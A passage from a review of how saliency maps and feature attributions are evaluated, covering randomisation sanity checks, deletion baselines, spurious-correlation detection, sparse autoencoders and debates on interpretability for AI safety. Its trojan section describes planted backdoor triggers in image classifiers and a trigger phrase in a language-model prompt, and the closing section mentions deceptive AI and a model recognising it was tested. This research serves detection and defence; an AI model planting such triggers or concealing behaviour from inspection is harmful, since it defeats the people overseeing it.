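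Ancona's results help explain why these two methods behave alike. The methods are equivalent in some networks, and even in others, such as Inception V3, both multiply a gradient term by the input's distance from the baseline. Randomising the weights changes only the gradient term, so the bird in the input remains visible in the map. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure dominated the product, especially in mostly empty images.

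| Method | Inputs shifted by −1 (map should stay the same) | Weights randomised (map should change) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | same | changes |
| Guided Backprop | same | hardly changes |
| Gradient times input | different | signs change, image still visible |
| Integrated gradients | different with a zero baseline, same with a black one | signs change, image still visible |

A method can pass either test for a bad reason. An edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any network, would pass the uniform shift test and fail the randomisation tests. Fresh random noise would do the opposite.

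### Disputes over the randomisation tests

In *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that integrated gradients had seemed insensitive to the weights because of how the study compared maps. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get an attribution of exactly zero from any network, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation between maps. Two lists of 784 numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the entries are zero in both lists and the rest are random positive numbers.

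When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to about 0.4. Multiplying one digit by two different lists of random numbers gives about the same correlation. When they included signs, the correlation between the maps was 0.0. They do not claim that this makes integrated gradients trustworthy, and they agree that people look at pictures, not correlations. Both sides' figures show that the signed attributions depend on the weights while the visible outline mostly does not, so a heatmap that hides the signs can make a random network look like a trained one.

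Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input. For Inception, an image classifier, the maps made without the multiplication soon looked random as they randomised the layers, and their structural similarity to the original map was about half that of the maps made with it. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge sentiment, the typical similarity to the original was close to zero for both versions. A word's attribution is a sum over the many numbers that encode the word, and they suggest that positive and negative terms cancel, so that little of the input's pattern survives. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, which would show how much of a map comes from the input alone.

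Even the failure of Guided Backprop is open to dispute. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may reasonably do the same. They therefore designed tasks in which they knew which object a map should highlight. In one, the image showed a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. It also worked on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

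This evidence consists mainly of example maps and covers random weights, not shuffled labels. It still shows that Guided Backprop responds to the network on some tasks. But the plain gradient also passed the new tests, so they give no reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the randomisation test is too weak to separate most methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking saliency methods by how much their maps change when a network's upper layers are randomised. They prove that, under mild conditions, a common measure of image similarity is lowest for statistically unrelated maps. Pure noise therefore gets an excellent score, and gradient maps of deep ReLU networks benefit because they are noisy. Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive the test, because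 the lower layers stay intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, so the grass should be blank in the maps from before and after randomisation.

Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the score fell. Guided Backprop and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This reverses their order in the randomisation test. Binder and several of the co-authors also developed layer-wise relevance propagation, but the proof about noise does not depend on this result.

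Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check. A pass shows that the model's weights affect the map. This is necessary for any debugging but far from sufficient, since noise calculated from the weights would also pass. A failure is a reason to distrust the method on that task, unless the correct map would also have stayed the same after randomisation.

### How removal affects faithfulness scores

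One weakness of the blurring test, which Binder and colleagues acknowledge, is that its result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied the deletion test, which replaces pixels in order from highest to lowest attribution and rates a method higher the faster the model's score falls. They applied it to more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed considerably depending on whether the replacement was noise, a single colour or something else.

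They proved that even with a linear model, the choice of replacement decides whether the test favours global or local attributions. If the test sets a feature to zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion get the best possible score. If it adds random noise instead, the plain gradient does. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output of a linear model by $w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, and this is exactly gradient times input. Noise of a given size changes the output by an amount that depends only on $w_i$, which is the gradient.

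Picard and colleagues tested methods from the existing literature for replacing a region of a picture. None of them removed the region's information while keeping the picture close to what the network normally sees, so Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to such tests still applies.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a clear case of scores depending on how patches are removed, in a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They measured the network's average confidence during deletion, where a lower figure is better. When they replaced patches with black ones, random order scored 0.355 and the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so none was clearly better than chance. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, so that it did not process them, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336. HiResCAM went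 from slightly worse than random to much better, at 0.417. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time and the study included none of Ancona's five methods, so its ranking of methods may not carry over to other settings. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat all such scores as complementary evidence, because the regions and the order of removal can also change the outcome.

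Even if researchers agreed on a replacement, they would still disagree about what to measure. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare eight criteria, one of which has the same form as Ancona's correlation at a fixed $n$. They prove that some of these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness, for example, measures how far the score falls without the highlighted features, while sufficiency measures how much of the score remains with only those features.

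Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a text classifier's score is 0.6 if either of two synonyms is present, plus 0.4 if a third word is present, and a review contains all three. Highlighting one synonym is better by sufficiency, because that word alone gives a score of 0.6, while the third word alone gives 0.4. Highlighting the third word is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.4, while removing one synonym leaves the score unchanged.

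Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a criterion has to justify it by the purpose of the explanation. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons with Shapley values, using the profile of an approved applicant as the baseline. The official interpretation of the rule gives two examples of a suitable comparison: the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the average among all applicants. Lenders therefore have some guidance on the baseline that analysts of photographs lack, although the two averages can still produce different reasons for the same refusal.

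## Saliency maps as a means of finding faults in AI systems

A safety reviewer needs to find faults that nobody suspects yet, and ordinary test scores often miss them. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, test images often contain the same misleading cues as the training images. A network that relies on such a cue, known as a shortcut, keeps scoring well until the data changes. A saliency map could in principle expose the shortcut earlier, because it is meant to show what the network used to reach its answer.

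### Faults that the reviewer does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can reveal planted faults in image classifiers (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. Before training, they added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same signal to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class, and as sound if it moved less than 10 per cent.

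The maps came from four methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They were scored by structural similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the faulty networks' maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The sound networks' maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61, although these networks ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not establish a fault.

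The harder case is an X-ray without the tag, since a reviewer who doesn't suspect tags has no reason to choose images that contain one. For such X-rays, the maps from faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the fault. On their scale, the three lower figures mean weak similarity, so the maps differed. But a reviewer has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and nothing in the difference points to a tag.

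A heatmap can only highlight what is in the image, so it cannot highlight a missing feature that led to an error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images and misclassified a sheep without the patch. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network, highlighted the sheep, and nothing in the map indicated that the network relied on the patch.

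Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Among people not warned about possible faults, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Warning people did not lower the median rating with SmoothGrad. The median was 2 only among people who had both the warning and TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept named in advance affects the prediction of a class.

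*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a single measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task.

### Planted trojans

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A smiley-face patch made the network label an image "bullfrog" about 96 per cent of the time, and a fork anywhere in the scene made it label the image "cicada" about 31 per cent of the time. For other trojans, the trigger was the style of the whole image, such as a jaguar-skin texture.

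Casper and colleagues made the task easy for 16 attribution methods by giving them images that already contained a trigger patch. They measured how well each map matched the patch's location in 100 images, for two networks, and compared the results with those of an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, sampled Shapley values and three other methods beat it modestly on average. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input did not.

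The test probably favours occlusion, because each trigger was a compact square that a sliding cover can hide. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features. The scoring may also mark down some correct maps, since a network might respond to only part of a patch, and a correct map would then not fill the square.

In practice, the reviewer usually doesn't have an image that contains the trigger. Feature synthesis avoids this problem by constructing images from scratch that push the network towards a chosen answer. One such method adjusts the internal settings of an image generator until it produces a patch that fools the network, and the reviewer then examines the patch for clues. Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods, two of them new, by asking 1,000 people to pick the true trigger from eight options, where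 guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. No single method enabled people to choose correctly more than 50 per cent of the time on average, and none worked for the style trojans. A real inspection would be harder, because the reviewer would have no list of options and trojans tend to be unusually strong associations.

### Real faults that maps exposed

Both studies are several years old and concern image classifiers with artificial faults. Saliency maps have also exposed real faults. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to two classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was an older type of classifier, not a deep network. For some horse pictures, its map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. The tag appeared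 in about a fifth of the horse pictures, and nobody had noticed it before.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". For the same horse pictures, a deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected that network's score.

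DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, which showed that something was wrong before they made any saliency maps. The maps then helped to locate the fault. They often highlighted the small markers that show which side of the body is which, and these markers looked different in the COVID-positive and COVID-negative collections. Swapping markers between images changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Tests on outside data can miss faults too. DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks also used differences in patients' position, which carried over from one dataset to the other.

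Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, question what the horse map proved on its own. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same data. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on no images in the third. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark as a clue, since their area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

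All five attribution methods in the study, including integrated gradients and ε-LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of which data the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue or noise during training explained at most 3 per cent. When Clark and colleagues recoded the pictures so that dark pixels had high values, ε-LRP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This fits the earlier finding that multiplying by the input leaves the picture visible in the map.

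The study has two weaknesses as evidence against saliency maps. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions, and the dispute over the 2018 randomisation tests showed that the signs can hold most of the information about the network. A watermark may also affect the output of a network that never learned to use it as a clue, in which case the map is correct to highlight it. Even so, a reviewer who looked only at brightness would have seen much the same map for a faulty network and a sound one.

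The horse case withstands this criticism better than most, because the two classifiers' maps differed on the same pictures and the cut-and-paste test confirmed the difference. In both real cases, the map suggested where to look, and an experiment on the network established that the fault existed.

People can also miss a fault when they look at maps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes in their collection without noticing that the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. They found this only when they grouped similar maps automatically, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also groups maps, to find shortcuts that vary from image to image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares how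 three networks rank the regions of an image: the one under test, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute. This method does not rely on a person to spot the shortcut, but someone still has to name the attribute first.

### Attribution inside language models

For language models, researchers often attribute an output to features inside the model instead of to the input words. They commonly get these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches a recognisable concept.

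Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested such attributions on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with a dictionary of 32,768 features. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the features as input, to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They attributed the probe's output to the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, using the average activation as the baseline. To check the results, they changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

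With a linear probe the three methods gave identical results, as Ancona's Proposition 4 would lead one to expect. Each reduces to the same product, where $w_j$ is the probe's weight for feature $j$, $x_j$ the feature's activation and $b_j$ its average:

$$R_j = w_j (x_j - b_j)$$

With a nonlinear probe the methods could differ, and their rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated much less with the measured effects. For attributions averaged over 2,000 sentences, the correlation with the size of the effects was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.20 to 0.28 for the nonlinear one. The correlation with the direction of the effects was slightly negative in every case and not statistically significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no evidence that they are faithful.

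The averaged figures for the linear probe are weaker evidence than they look. Averaging the formula over many sentences leaves $w_j$ times the difference between a feature's mean in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean in the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to arbitrary. The attributions for single sentences do not have this problem, but they still correlated only weakly with the direction of the effects. Among features that were active in the sentence, the average correlation was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one.

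The attributions describe a linear probe exactly, but part of the remaining gap may arise because GPT-2 does not use the same features as the probe. The baselines also differed, since the attributions compared each feature with its average, while the experiment on single sentences set it to zero.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so they would know what changed the sentiment. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the changed features fairly well, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52 at best. As with the missing hospital tag, attributions were much better at detecting something present than something absent.

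The features that sparse autoencoders find may not be what researchers think they are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, though they accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

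Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues used a check similar in spirit to the 2018 randomisation tests. They compared a fully trained autoencoder with versions that had some parts restricted to random values. In one test, a language model described each feature, and a second copy of that model used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The best restricted version was nearly as accurate as the fully trained one on these predictions (0.87 against 0.90) and nearly as good at finding single features that track a concept (0.69 against 0.72). The two scored about the same on editing facts in the model, such as making it place Paris in Japan (0.73 against 0.72).

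However, the best version is only loosely "random". Each of its dictionary entries could move away from its random starting direction as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or more, which allows a component of up to 0.6 in a new direction. Versions with completely frozen entries scored lower on editing (0.57 to 0.62) and on reconstruction (0.58 against 0.85). Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method. A reviewer still needs a separate test of whether the model uses a feature, even when the feature has a convincing label and good scores.

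### Training the model to handle missing inputs

Guide Labs, whose business is interpretable models, proposes changing the model instead of the explanation method. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, with Julius Adebayo as last author, argue that attribution fails on ordinary models because those models were not trained to handle the altered inputs that attribution depends on.

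Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing text in which a random share of the tokens (words or parts of words), from none to all, has been replaced by a mask symbol. The model therefore learns to treat the mask as missing information. To find a token's attribution, one masks it and records how much the output's score falls. This is Occlusion-1 with a baseline familiar from training, so it answers the objection that zeros or grey squares are arbitrary and unfamiliar to the model. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

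Features can still interact when the baseline is familiar to the model. Suppose a prompt contains a trojan's trigger phrase twice and either copy is enough to set it off. Masking one copy changes nothing, so each gets an attribution of zero, although together they cause the behaviour. Proposition 4 still applies, as it does to any method that gives each feature one number. Because the training covers every amount of masking, a reviewer can also mask groups of words and still give the model a familiar kind of input. Masking both copies would expose the trigger, but the reviewer again has to know which groups to try.

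Masking also measures what a word adds to the rest of the text. If the context makes a masked word easy to guess, the model may fill it in, and the word can get a low score even though it matters.

Steerling-8B also divides each output score exactly into contributions from named concepts and a remainder. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's label can be incomplete. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, so its contribution is numerically correct but its label is misleading. A fairness reviewer who relies on the label could miss that gender information influenced the score.

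### Positions on interpretability as a safety tool

The wider debate about interpretability and AI safety is mainly about tools that read a model's internal activity, such as sparse autoencoders, and only indirectly about saliency maps of inputs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers need to understand AI models before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

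Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubted that such reliability was attainable in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda's reasons include the errors of current tools and the difficulty of ruling out deception, since a search that finds none may have missed it. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one of several layers of defence, and later gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describing a turn towards practical work, to be judged by measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in today's models. One influence was Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

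Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that large networks, like other complex systems, may not reduce to mechanisms simple enough for people to understand, and that safety should not depend on finding such mechanisms. They preferred to study and control patterns across the whole network.
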